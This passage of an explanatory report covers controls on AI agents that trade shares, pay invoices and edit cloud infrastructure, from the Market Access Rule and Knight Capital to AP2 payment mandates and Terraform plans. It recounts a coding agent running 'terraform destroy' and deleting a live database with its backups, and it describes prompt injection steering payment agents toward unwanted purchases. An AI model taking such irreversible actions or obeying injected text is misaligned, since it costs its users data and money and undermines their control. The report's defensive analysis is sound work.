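6. After the trade, the customer gets a notification, and surveillance software looks for signs of manipulation.

The third and fourth steps may involve different firms. Robinhood, a US retail broker, earns money by sending customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges, according to The Information. If a trading firm fills an order itself, the order never reaches an exchange, so the exchange's limits do not apply to it.

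### The US Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. The rule covers orders a broker sends for customers, orders customers send through the broker's access, and trades with the broker's own money. It places duties on the broker, not on the customer or the agent's developer.

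The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the broker's controls must do. They must block orders that would exceed a preset credit limit for the customer or a preset capital limit for the whole firm. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size, measured order by order or over a short period. Other controls must ensure that orders comply with all regulatory requirements.

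The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception. SEC staff let a broker hand specific regulatory controls to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, but only if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. A retail customer's agent can't qualify, so the broker can't count the agent's checks among its own controls.

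At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the financial controls as the basis for that certification.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its order router kept filling orders that were already complete. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, some of it for other brokers' customers. The router split each incoming order into smaller ones and sent those to the market.

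In the preceding days, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that switched it on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old function, without retesting the function. When 212 retail orders triggered the function, it sent smaller orders continuously, no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold.

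The orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would have stopped very few of them. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted net purchases in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of net sales in 74 others.

A limit on the total could have worked. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second.

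Knight instead relied on people to notice problems. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails naming the disabled function, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

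When the rule took effect, Knight had reviewed its controls mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule.

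An agent can repeat this failure on a small scale if it resends an order because it hasn't learned that the order filled. One of the controls the SEC found missing at Knight compares the orders going out with the orders that came in. It would help here too, whether the fault lies in an old function or in a language model.

### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, trading is algorithmic when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. An agent that trades without approval seems to fit that description. A technical standard called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), sets out the detailed duties. The UK kept a copy after leaving the EU.

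RTS 6 covers more of an algorithm's life cycle than the US rule does. A firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before deploying it with preset limits on, for example, the number of instruments and the value of orders. Knight had no written procedure for deploying code to its router.

During trading, the firm must apply price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price, and caps on order value and volume. It must also limit the number of messages it sends. Another control counts how many times a strategy has run and disables it after a set number until a designated employee turns it back on. This control could have stopped Knight's router if the count ran outside the faulty function.

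Under European Commission rules, pre-trade controls test orders before they leave the firm, real-time alerts warn of disorderly trading or a breached limit, and post-trade controls track the firm's market and credit risk. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. That is fast for a person, but a system like Knight's, which made almost 1,500 trades a second, could make thousands of trades in that time.

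The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every venue it uses. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality".

Each year, the firm must assess its systems and write a validation report. The internal audit function, if there is one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Knight's review of its existing controls would have been a poor substitute for this test, because controls that work at normal volumes can still fail under load.

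RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue. A private customer who uses an agent isn't an investment firm. Her broker would have to apply its controls to her orders if it gave her direct access, but an ordinary trading app usually doesn't provide that. Software that only routes orders isn't algorithmic trading under MiFID II either, so RTS 6 may not require anyone to test the agent. A broker that supplies the agent would find it harder to argue that it only routes orders.

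Neither regime mentions language models. US regulators had begun to comment on agents by 2026, and FINRA's annual oversight report named agents acting without human validation as an emerging risk, according to Finder, a site that compares financial products.

### What Robinhood lets an agent do

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) opened a beta in which customers could connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol. The agents could trade only shares at first, with options and cryptocurrency added later. At the end of September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app. These need no technical setup, and customers choose a model from a list. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood itself said only that eligible US customers would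 get the agents "soon". By late October, its chief executive had told investors that customers could trade through agents in the app, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

The strongest control is a dedicated account. An agent can trade only with the money its owner puts there, so a bad instruction can't sell the shares in the owner's main account. Roberts reported that customers can also limit how much the built-in agents trade at a time.

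The separation doesn't apply to information. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An agent that only trades 10,000 dollars in one account has no obvious need for this data, and anyone who manipulates the agent could try to obtain it. The principle of least privilege would limit what the agent can read as well as what it can trade.

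Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says approval of each trade is on by default for built-in agents, and the customer can turn it off. For outside agents, Robinhood promised at launch that the agent would preview orders "when appropriate". This check is weak because it relies on the agent to describe its own order. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out separate trade approvals for outside agents.

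Robinhood sends a notification after every trade and shows a live feed of the agent's activity. Both come too late to prevent a trade, but they can show that an agent is trading too often, and the customer can then disconnect it with one tap. Robinhood describes this as a way to pause trading but doesn't promise that it cancels pending orders, so the customer should check for those separately.

### Thirty million tool uses a day

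By late September, Robinhood customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts, about one for every 190 customers. Robinhood said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described the agents as "transacting" that often, which makes the number sound like a count of trades rather than tool uses.

A tool use can be as minor as looking up a share price. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from the period when agents could trade only shares. One placed orders, one cancelled them, and the other eight retrieved information or simulated an order. Thirty million tool uses a day across 150,000 accounts averages 200 per account. An agent that checked one price every minute of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day would use a tool 390 times without trading.

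The amount traded is also too small for 30 million trades a day. Finder later put the total at more than $1.6 billion, from about 200,000 accounts. If agents had made 30 million trades a day for just 20 days, the average trade would have been worth less than three dollars.

The 30 million figure therefore shows that agents query Robinhood's systems constantly, but it provides almost no information about how often they trade or whether they make money. The account balances are more informative. In October, Robinhood reported that the accounts held more than $250 million, or roughly $1,250 each if there were 200,000 of them. There may be a few large accounts and many empty ones. In July, a Robinhood vice president told The Information that customers were mostly experimenting, and that some seemed to use the agents mainly for research.

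### Agents at other brokers

According to Finder, Webull also lets customers connect their own agents and supports a wider range of products, including futures. Futures require more caution than shares bought with cash because losses can exceed the money in the account, so a dedicated account no longer limits how much a customer can lose.

SoFi takes a more restrictive approach. Its Composer tool carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed before risking any money, though the fixed rules limit what the software can do when the market changes.

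Roberts reported that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents. But Finder says Public keeps its AI inside its own app, so customers should check what Public currently offers. Customers comparing brokers should also find out whether approvals come from the broker or the agent, and whether the broker enforces the customer's limits.

### A 10,000-dollar account meets the checks

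Suppose the trading agent's account holds 10,000 dollars in cash, the broker doesn't lend against it, and the customer has turned approvals off and set no limits of her own. The checks would probably work like this:

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders 500 shares at 40 dollars instead of 500 dollars' worth | The broker refuses because the account has too little money |
| Offers 400 dollars each for 12 shares that trade at 40 | The account can afford the order, but a price check should reject it |
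| Sends the same 500-dollar order ten times after a timeout | A duplicate check may stop the repeats; otherwise the agent buys 5,000 dollars' worth |
| Buys and resells with the full balance every trading day for five months | Every order passes, and trading costs of 0.1 per cent a round take almost 1,000 dollars |
| Puts all the money into one volatile share | The order passes |
| Repeatedly places orders and cancels them | Each order passes, but surveillance may notice the pattern later |
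| Buys the same small company's shares as thousands of other agents | The order passes |

The duplicate check is the hardest to predict. Ten identical orders within a minute look like a fault, but a customer may have asked the agent to buy $500 worth every time the price falls. The agent's software can give each intended purchase its own idempotency key, so that the broker can recognise a retry without guessing from the timing.

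As with payments, ordinary orders can each pass every check and still make no sense together. The customer can partly guard against this by limiting the number of trades per day and the share of the account held in any one company.

### Unsuitable trades

The Market Access Rule protects brokers and markets from uncontrolled orders. It doesn't require anyone to check whether a purchase is wise for the customer. If an agent puts a customer's whole 10,000-dollar account into one share and the price falls by 30 per cent, she loses 3,000 dollars without any check having failed. If she had capped each company at a tenth of the account, she would have lost 300 dollars.

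Robinhood's agentic accounts are self-directed, so the customer makes the investment decisions. US law might treat an agent that recommends trades as an investment adviser, but lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, consider this unresolved. They also can't say whether the adviser would be the developer, the platform or someone else. Until that is settled, a customer can't assume that anyone will test whether the agent's strategy suits her.

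Even a good suitability check needs information the agent may lack. An agent might see that a customer has 10,000 dollars in cash but not that she needs the money for rent in three weeks. The customer can help by stating the purpose of the account and keeping her rent money elsewhere.

### Patterns that look like manipulation

Suppose the agent tries to buy shares cheaply by placing a large order just below the market price. It cancels when the price rises, places another order and cancels again. Others in the market may then overestimate demand. If a person did this to mislead other traders, it could be spoofing, a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them.

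US law on futures and other derivatives defines spoofing partly by intent, and many US theories of fraud and manipulation also require a guilty state of mind. The Husch Blackwell lawyers point out that it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent generates and withdraws orders by its own logic. The US derivatives regulator told firms in December 2024 that existing requirements apply to AI, but its advisory didn't address this problem.

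European law depends less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can be manipulative if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. RTS 6 also requires the firms it covers to run automated surveillance for manipulation. A customer could therefore face questions about a pattern of orders that neither she nor the agent's developer planned.

Surveillance has to look across many orders, because a single cancelled order is normal. It should also look across accounts. If a customer's agent sells a share while she buys it in her main account, the two orders could match and create the appearance of trading without any change of owner. A broker can prevent this by blocking trades between a customer's own orders. It is harder to distinguish an agent that cancels orders because its assessment keeps changing from one that someone has told to mislead the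 market.

### Many agents making the same trade

The hardest errors to stop involve orders that are harmless individually. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy $500 of shares in a small company that normally trades $5 million a day. Together, they double its trading volume. Every order is within its account's limits and has a sensible price, so checks on individual customers won't block it.

Agents may act alike because many use the same few models, read the same news and follow similar instructions. Robinhood is offering one of OpenAI's smaller models free until the end of 2026, which may lead many customers to choose it. Roberts describes agents moving into or out of an asset together, but only as a hypothetical. Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes show how this could happen, but no comparable crash caused by retail agents is on record.

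Knight's error gives some idea of how much trading it takes to move a price. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume, and the price moved by over 10 per cent. Knight made these trades within 45 minutes, and the same number spread over a day would probably have moved prices less.

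In October, Robinhood's agentic accounts were too small to do this to a large company's shares. Together they held about $250 million, much less than Knight's unwanted positions. They could still affect a thinly traded share if enough agents chose it at once. Predictable agents can also lose money without causing a crash, because other traders can buy before them and sell to them at a higher price.

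A broker can notice this kind of crowding because it sees the orders from all its agentic accounts. It could delay agents' purchases when they exceed a set percentage of a stock's normal volume, or ask each customer to confirm. The delay would also hold up customers whose agents had found a good reason to buy, and it wouldn't cover agents at other brokers. Exchanges see orders from every broker and can pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move, but by then some of the agents have already bought.

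## Invoices and payments

The billing agent needs different controls for issuing invoices to customers and paying suppliers. An invoice moves no money, but it has tax and accounting effects that the company can't undo by deleting it. If the agent pays a supplier by mistake, the company may be unable to recover the money, even though the records are easy to correct.

### What an issued invoice sets in motion

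An invoice is a tax document, and it also creates a receivable, which is the amount the customer owes. Many accounting systems record revenue when they post the invoice, although accounting standards tie revenue to delivery of the goods or service. If an agent bills 10,000 euros plus 2,000 euros of value-added tax (VAT) when the correct amounts are 1,000 and 200, the books overstate the customer's debt by 10,800 euros and may overstate revenue by 9,000. Under the EU's VAT Directive, whoever puts VAT on an invoice owes it, so the company may owe an extra 1,800 euros until it corrects the error.

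The company corrects the invoice by issuing a credit note, a second document that refers to the first and reduces it, here by 9,000 euros plus 1,800 euros of VAT. Deleting the invoice wouldn't help, because the customer may already have reclaimed the tax, and a gap in the invoice numbers can look like a hidden sale to an inspector. The agent therefore doesn't need the ability to delete invoices. Its credit notes need limits too, because a mistaken one cancels a debt that the customer really owes.

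Several European countries now require e-invoices between domestic businesses. These are structured data files that the customer's software can read, so an ordinary PDF doesn't qualify. The main dates are:

| Where | Duty to receive | Duty to issue |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027 if turnover exceeds 800,000 euros; 1 January 2028 for others |
| Belgium | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
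| Poland | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2026 for the largest firms; 1 April 2026 for most others; 1 January 2027 for the smallest |
| France | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 for large and mid-sized firms; 1 September 2027 for smaller ones |
| Sales between EU countries | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 |

In Poland, invoices must pass through a state platform, and a seller can't withdraw one that the platform has accepted. The United States has no general requirement of this kind. The Polish platform checks an invoice's format, but it would still accept a price ten times too high. A company should therefore compare the agent's draft with the contract price before submitting it, and hold any month-end batch of invoices whose total differs sharply from the previous month's.

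### Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting were working on the last day of the financial year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. If the financial year ends on 31 December 2026, the agent's controls must be working by then, and management will publish its conclusion in early 2027. A company that introduces the agent in December has little time to gather evidence that a monthly control works.

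Management can't call its controls effective if it finds a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would go unnoticed. An agent that can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment could create such a weakness, depending on the sums involved and whether another control would catch the error.

The agent also makes testing harder. An auditor can often test a conventional automated control with a single transaction, provided the company controls changes to the program, because the same code handles the next one the same way. A language model may handle two similar invoices differently, and its supplier may update it. Showing that a control works is easier if the control is in the policy check, outside the model. Changes to the model, its instructions and the rules then need the same approval as changes to other financial software.

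### From purchase order to bank statement

Invoice 2291 from supplier S-204 asks for 1,840 euros for 40 boxes of printer paper at 46 euros each. The billing agent would handle it like this:

1. It records the invoice number and checks whether the company has already paid that invoice.
2. It compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, a check called three-way matching. If the warehouse received only 38 boxes, the company owes 1,748 euros, and the agent puts the invoice on hold.
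3. It takes the payee's name and account from the supplier file and compares them with the invoice.
4. It requests approval if the amount exceeds the company's threshold.
5. The payment system releases the money, using a credential that the agent doesn't hold.
6. Software compares the bank statement with the company's ledger, which is called reconciliation. It should find any payment that left twice, went to the wrong account or never left.

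Matching an invoice against the purchase order and delivery record works only if the three documents come from different people. If the agent fills in the delivery record from the supplier's own delivery note, and the supplier ships 38 boxes but writes 40, an invoice for 40 will pass, so the warehouse has to count the boxes. The bank statement should also come straight from the bank, because an agent that prepares both sides of a reconciliation can make the same mistake in each.

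Invoices for services are harder to match than invoices for goods. A month of legal advice, for example, involves no delivery to count, so the employee who ordered it has to confirm that the work took place.

### Payment-redirection fraud

In payment-redirection fraud, a criminal poses as a real supplier and asks the customer to pay a genuine debt into a different account. The criminal has often broken into the supplier's email and waits until an invoice is due. The message can have the right amount, order number and tone.

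The FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. That category also includes other frauds run through hacked or imitated email accounts. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counts payment redirection separately and put 2024 losses at A$152.6 million. Neither figure includes unreported losses.

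An employee has to call the supplier on the number already on file, as in the earlier rule for changed bank details. Replying to the email is useless as a check, because the criminal may answer. An incoming call from someone claiming to be the supplier proves little, particularly now that software can imitate voices.

Banks can catch some of these payments. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorises a transfer in euros. The agent has to take the name from the supplier file, because a name and account number copied from a fraudulent invoice may well match. The payer can also continue after a warning, so the company's software should stop the payment on a mismatch instead of leaving the choice to the agent. Companies can opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk, which would leave a month-end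 run without it.

### A payment request that times out

Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay invoice 2291. The bank pays, but a network fault loses its reply. The agent's software can't tell this from a request that never arrived, so it tries again. An idempotency key, a unique label on the request, determines what happens next:

| Time | Without a key | With the key `S204-2291` |
|---|---|---|
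| 10:00:00 | The bank pays 1,840 euros, and its reply is lost | The bank stores the key, pays 1,840 euros and saves the result; its reply is lost |
| 10:00:30 | The software retries, and the bank treats this as a new request | The software retries with the same key |
| 10:00:31 | The bank pays another 1,840 euros | The bank finds the key and returns the saved result |
| Total paid | 3,680 euros | 1,840 euros |

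Ordinary code should create the idempotency key from the supplier and invoice numbers and save it before the first payment attempt. If the language model generates a new key for each call, the bank will treat a retry as a separate payment. A key based on the invoice also prevents a double payment when two agents pick up the same invoice. Each instalment needs its own suffix on the key, or the bank will treat the second as a repeat of the first.

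The bank has to check and store the key in a single uninterrupted step, as with the running total for a spending limit. It should also refuse a known key that arrives with a different amount or payee, since the mismatch indicates an error rather than a retry.

Many services delete idempotency keys after a set period, sometimes as short as a day, so an agent that retries after a long weekend could pay twice. Before a late retry, or with a bank that doesn't support keys, the software should look up the payment by its reference. A "not found" result may only mean that the bank hasn't recorded the payment yet. Keys also don't help when a supplier sends the same bill under two invoice numbers, so invoice matching has to catch those duplicates.

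### How a bank or merchant knows the payer agreed

A bank usually relies on a company's list of authorised people, each with a login and a limit. An online merchant relies on card details and sometimes on the cardholder confirming the purchase with the bank. Both methods assume a person is taking part. Two industry leaders warned that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

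The delegated token that identifies the agent inside the company is of limited use with outside merchants, because they have no reason to trust the company's authorisation server. The company can register the agent with its own bank as a separate user that may prepare payments but not release them. It can't make a similar arrangement with every merchant, so a signed mandate from the payer is meant to serve instead.

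### The four mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, replaced the names "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate", which still appear in Google's announcement, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate, one for what the agent buys and one for how it pays. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase:

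| Mandate | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted merchants, items and quantities | The merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits such as permitted payees, an amount range, a card and a time window | The payment credential's provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | One basket, at the price the merchant signed | The merchant |
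| Closed Payment Mandate | One payee, amount and payment method for that basket | The same parties as for the open Payment Mandate |

In the words of UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping protocol, the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds".

Suppose the finance manager wants the agent to buy ten boxes of paper from either of two merchants for at most 200 euros, and won't be available when it finds an offer. The purchase would run like this:

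1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows them to the manager. She approves, and the surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agent finds ten boxes for 184 euros. The merchant signs a description of the basket.
3. The agent fills in the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed basket, so nobody can use the payment for a different one.
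4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, tests the payment against the manager's limits and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant tests the basket against the permitted items and passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this purchase.
6. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

If the manager is present, she approves the closed mandates herself and doesn't need the open ones. A merchant that is unsure what she wants can return an error that requires her to come back and confirm.

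For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. Enforcing the budget requires a running total of payments, as with any other spending limit.

AP2 suits shopping basket purchases better than invoices due in 30 days. The specification lets developers use other signed objects in place of the basket, so a supplier could in principle sign an invoice together with its bank details. A criminal who had broken into only the supplier's email couldn't change the account number without invalidating the signature.

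### Where a valid mandate can still go wrong

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates are meant to limit the damage. An agent misled by text on a merchant's page can still buy the worse of two permitted products, but it can't spend 500 euros if the limit is 200.

That protection depends on the limits being right, and the agent drafts them. If a manipulated product listing leads the agent to propose the wrong item or too high a maximum, and the manager approves without noticing, every later signature will still be valid. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user intended. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high in at least one of five ways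 of deploying it. Their demonstrations covered all eight, but on a system they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment to test.

An agent might also try to sign two purchases under one open mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* forbids the agent to release a second closed mandate until a receipt has rejected the first. A timeout doesn't count as a rejection, so the agent has to wait or ask. But the credential provider, network and processor may refuse overlapping mandates and don't have to. Compliance then depends on the agent, which the protocol doesn't trust, unless ordinary code controls the agent's signing key, which the documentation suggests as one solution.

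Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied this problem at eBay before version 0.2 came out. Their verifier stores a one-time number from each mandate and rejects any request that reuses that number. It also checks that the request comes from the right agent and goes to the right merchant. In simulations, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. A comparison system that checked only signatures and expiry dates had no test for reuse, so it inevitably stopped none.

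The verifier is stricter than an idempotency key. It marks the mandate as used before the payment runs, and it rejects any retry instead of returning the first result. If the payment then fails at the bank, the agent can't retry with the same mandate, and the merchant goes unpaid until someone issues a new one.

Developers also have to be careful with units. In a closed Payment Mandate, AP2 expresses amounts in whole cents, so 19900 means $199. The amount-range field also uses cents, yet its example shows a maximum of 100.50. The budget field has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If the company means dollars and the verifier reads cents, that budget will stop the agent at $10. If the company writes its budget in cents and the verifier reads dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times the intended amount.

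### Weaknesses across payment protocols

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of agentic commerce, compared AP2 with seven other protocols and interfaces. None covered all five of the review's areas: the agent's integrity, authorisation of transactions, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. The review describes 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system causes harm in another. It considers four of them the most immediate risks:

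- Text that the agent reads triggers a payment.
- A tool supplies false data, such as a wrong price, and the agent decides accordingly.
- The agent decides correctly, but a tool changes the payment afterwards.
- A compromised plug-in or other software component silently alters transactions.

Mandates work best against a tool that changes a payment after the agent has decided to make it. If a payment plug-in replaces the account number, the payment no longer matches what the agent signed. If the agent is given a false price, the mandate's only protection is its spending limit. An attacker can also use a series of payments that each stay below the threshold for money-laundering reports. This takes longer to become apparent, and no single mandate would reveal the pattern.

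Mao and colleagues call two of the 12 routes speculative. They concentrate on blockchain and web-based payments and mostly leave out ordinary bank transfers. They also describe AP2 in terms of negotiated "payment intents" and escrow, which poorly match the mandates in version 0.2. The review is therefore more useful as a list of things to test than as a rating of the current protocol.

### Card schemes and virtual cards for agents

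The card networks have started their own schemes for agent payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has agents sign their web requests so that merchants can tell approved agents from unknown bots. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't by itself prove that the user authorized the specific purchase.

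Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to standardise the evidence of a user's consent. AP2 standardises how the user delegates authority, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop common specifications from both. The alliance says members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Rival networks may therefore end up accepting the same proof of consent.

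A virtual card is simpler because the merchant doesn't have to change anything. The company's card issuer creates a separate card number for the agent, with a spending limit, a list of allowed merchants and an expiry date, and refuses any payment that breaks these limits. In *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, Cross (2026) reports that the payment processor FIS began advocating such cards for agents in October 2026. Walmart also planned to let customers cap an agent's spending or approve its purchases, starting in November.

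An agent cannot exceed the limits on a virtual card, but the issuer usually sees only the merchant and the total. An agent with a 200-euro card could therefore spend the full amount on the wrong paper. A Checkout Mandate would prevent this.

### One amount and one payee

European law takes a narrower view of consent than an open mandate does. For an online payment, strong customer authentication requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the dynamic-linking rule ties the result to one amount and one payee. The options compare like this:

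| Method | Amount | Payee | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European strong authentication | One | One | The payer's bank or card issuer |
| AP2 with the user present | One | One | The merchant and the payment parties |
| AP2 with the user absent | Any within the limits | Any on the list | The merchant and the payment parties |
| Virtual card for an agent | Up to a limit | Any on the list | The card issuer |

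A purchase with the manager present comes close to meeting the European rule, because she sees the exact amount and payee and her approval covers only those. It doesn't automatically meet the rule, though, because AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign for her, and the card issuer would have to accept that signature as her authentication.

The mismatch is greater when the user is absent, because she authenticated before anyone knew that the price would be 184 euros or which of the two merchants would receive it. An open mandate therefore doesn't appear to satisfy dynamic linking by itself. AP2 lets the card issuer interrupt a purchase and ask the user to confirm, but then the agent can't complete the purchase on its own.

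Two exemptions from strong authentication may help. An issuer can skip it for online payments of up to 30 euros, until the payments since the last authentication total more than 100 euros or number more than five. Companies can also skip it when they use a dedicated corporate payment system that the regulator accepts as equally secure, which suits the billing agent better. Batch authentication also works for an ordinary supplier run, because the manager knows every payee and the total by the time of authentication.

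### Why banks block agents

Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all stop outside agents from moving customers' money without authorisation, but let them read account data. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week. That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. Either few customers have tried using such agents, or Schwab doesn't recognise most of the agents that log in.

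The second explanation is plausible because a borrowed password hides the agent's identity. The bank also can't see what the customer asked for, and a manipulated agent could make many payments before anyone noticed. When a payment is disputed, card rules written for human buyers currently leave the merchant with the loss by default, according to Cross. Banks may also have a commercial motive, since an agent could move idle deposits to whichever bank pays the most interest.

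In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published a set of principles for agentic commerce. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) describes this as a call for common standards when payment companies were already going ahead without them. According to Cross, banks most want proof that an agent has permission to spend. Kaushik breaks this down into what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

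A company can use a billing agent without waiting for an agreed standard. It can ask its bank for a corporate connection through which the agent uploads payments and an employee releases them. The bank then knows which software prepared the payment and which person approved it, and nobody has to share a password.

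## Creating, changing and deleting cloud resources

The platform agent can change its company's cloud account in two ways. It can send a command straight to the cloud provider, which usually takes effect at once. Or it can edit a text file that describes what the account should contain, and other software then makes the change. The second way is slower, but it allows a check before the change takes effect.

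### From a text file to a running database

Engineers call the second way infrastructure as code. They keep descriptions of servers, networks and databases in files, and review them like any other software. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) lists Terraform as one of the two dominant tools. A Terraform file states the wanted result and leaves the steps to Terraform. A simplified entry for an online shop's order database might look like this:

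```
resource "database" "orders" {
  size                = "medium"
  deletion_protection = true
}
```

A change takes three steps:

1. Someone edits the file, for example from `medium` to `large`.
2. The command `terraform plan` lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Nothing in the cloud has changed yet.
3. The command `terraform apply` carries out the plan.

To make the plan, Terraform also needs its state file, a record of the real resources it manages. If that record is wrong, the plan will be wrong too. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes using the coding agent Claude Code on a new laptop in February 2026. The laptop had no state file, so Terraform treated his cloud account as empty and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to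 delete the duplicates.

Grigorev then gave the agent an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, which brought in a state file listing his live course platform, and ran `terraform destroy`. That command deletes everything listed in the state file, so it deleted the platform's network, servers, automatic backups and database, which held two and a half years of student work. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) reported that he told readers he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He now keeps the state file in shared storage, reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

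### A resize that deletes the database

Suppose a team asks the platform agent to move the order database from medium to large before a sale. The plan should end with this line:

`Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.`

While editing the file, the agent also changes the label `orders` to `orders_main`, to match the labels in other files. Terraform uses that label to match each entry to its state file. It now finds one database that it has never created and another that the file no longer mentions:

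`Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.`

If this plan runs, the company gets its large database, but with no orders in it. The edit to the file looks harmless because it changes only two words. Talk Python recounts a second-hand story in which an AI-written change slightly renamed a production database and Terraform deleted it. Changing some settings has the same effect. For example, Amazon's database service can't switch on encryption for an existing database, so Terraform replaces the database instead.

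Terraform has two safeguards against this. A `moved` entry records that the old and new labels refer to the same database, but the agent has to remember to add it. The `prevent_destroy` setting blocks any plan that would delete the database. But that setting is part of the database's entry, so renaming the entry removes the old database's protection. The company therefore needs a check that the agent's edit can't remove.

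### Testing the plan before it runs

Terraform can export a plan as structured data, with the intended action for each resource. A policy check can then apply rules like these:

| What the plan contains | Decision |
|---|---|
| A new size for an existing database, from an approved list | Allow |
| Deletion or replacement of a production database | Escalate to an engineer |
| A new permission that covers all actions or all resources | Escalate to an engineer |
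| A change to permissions or networks with no plan attached | Deny |

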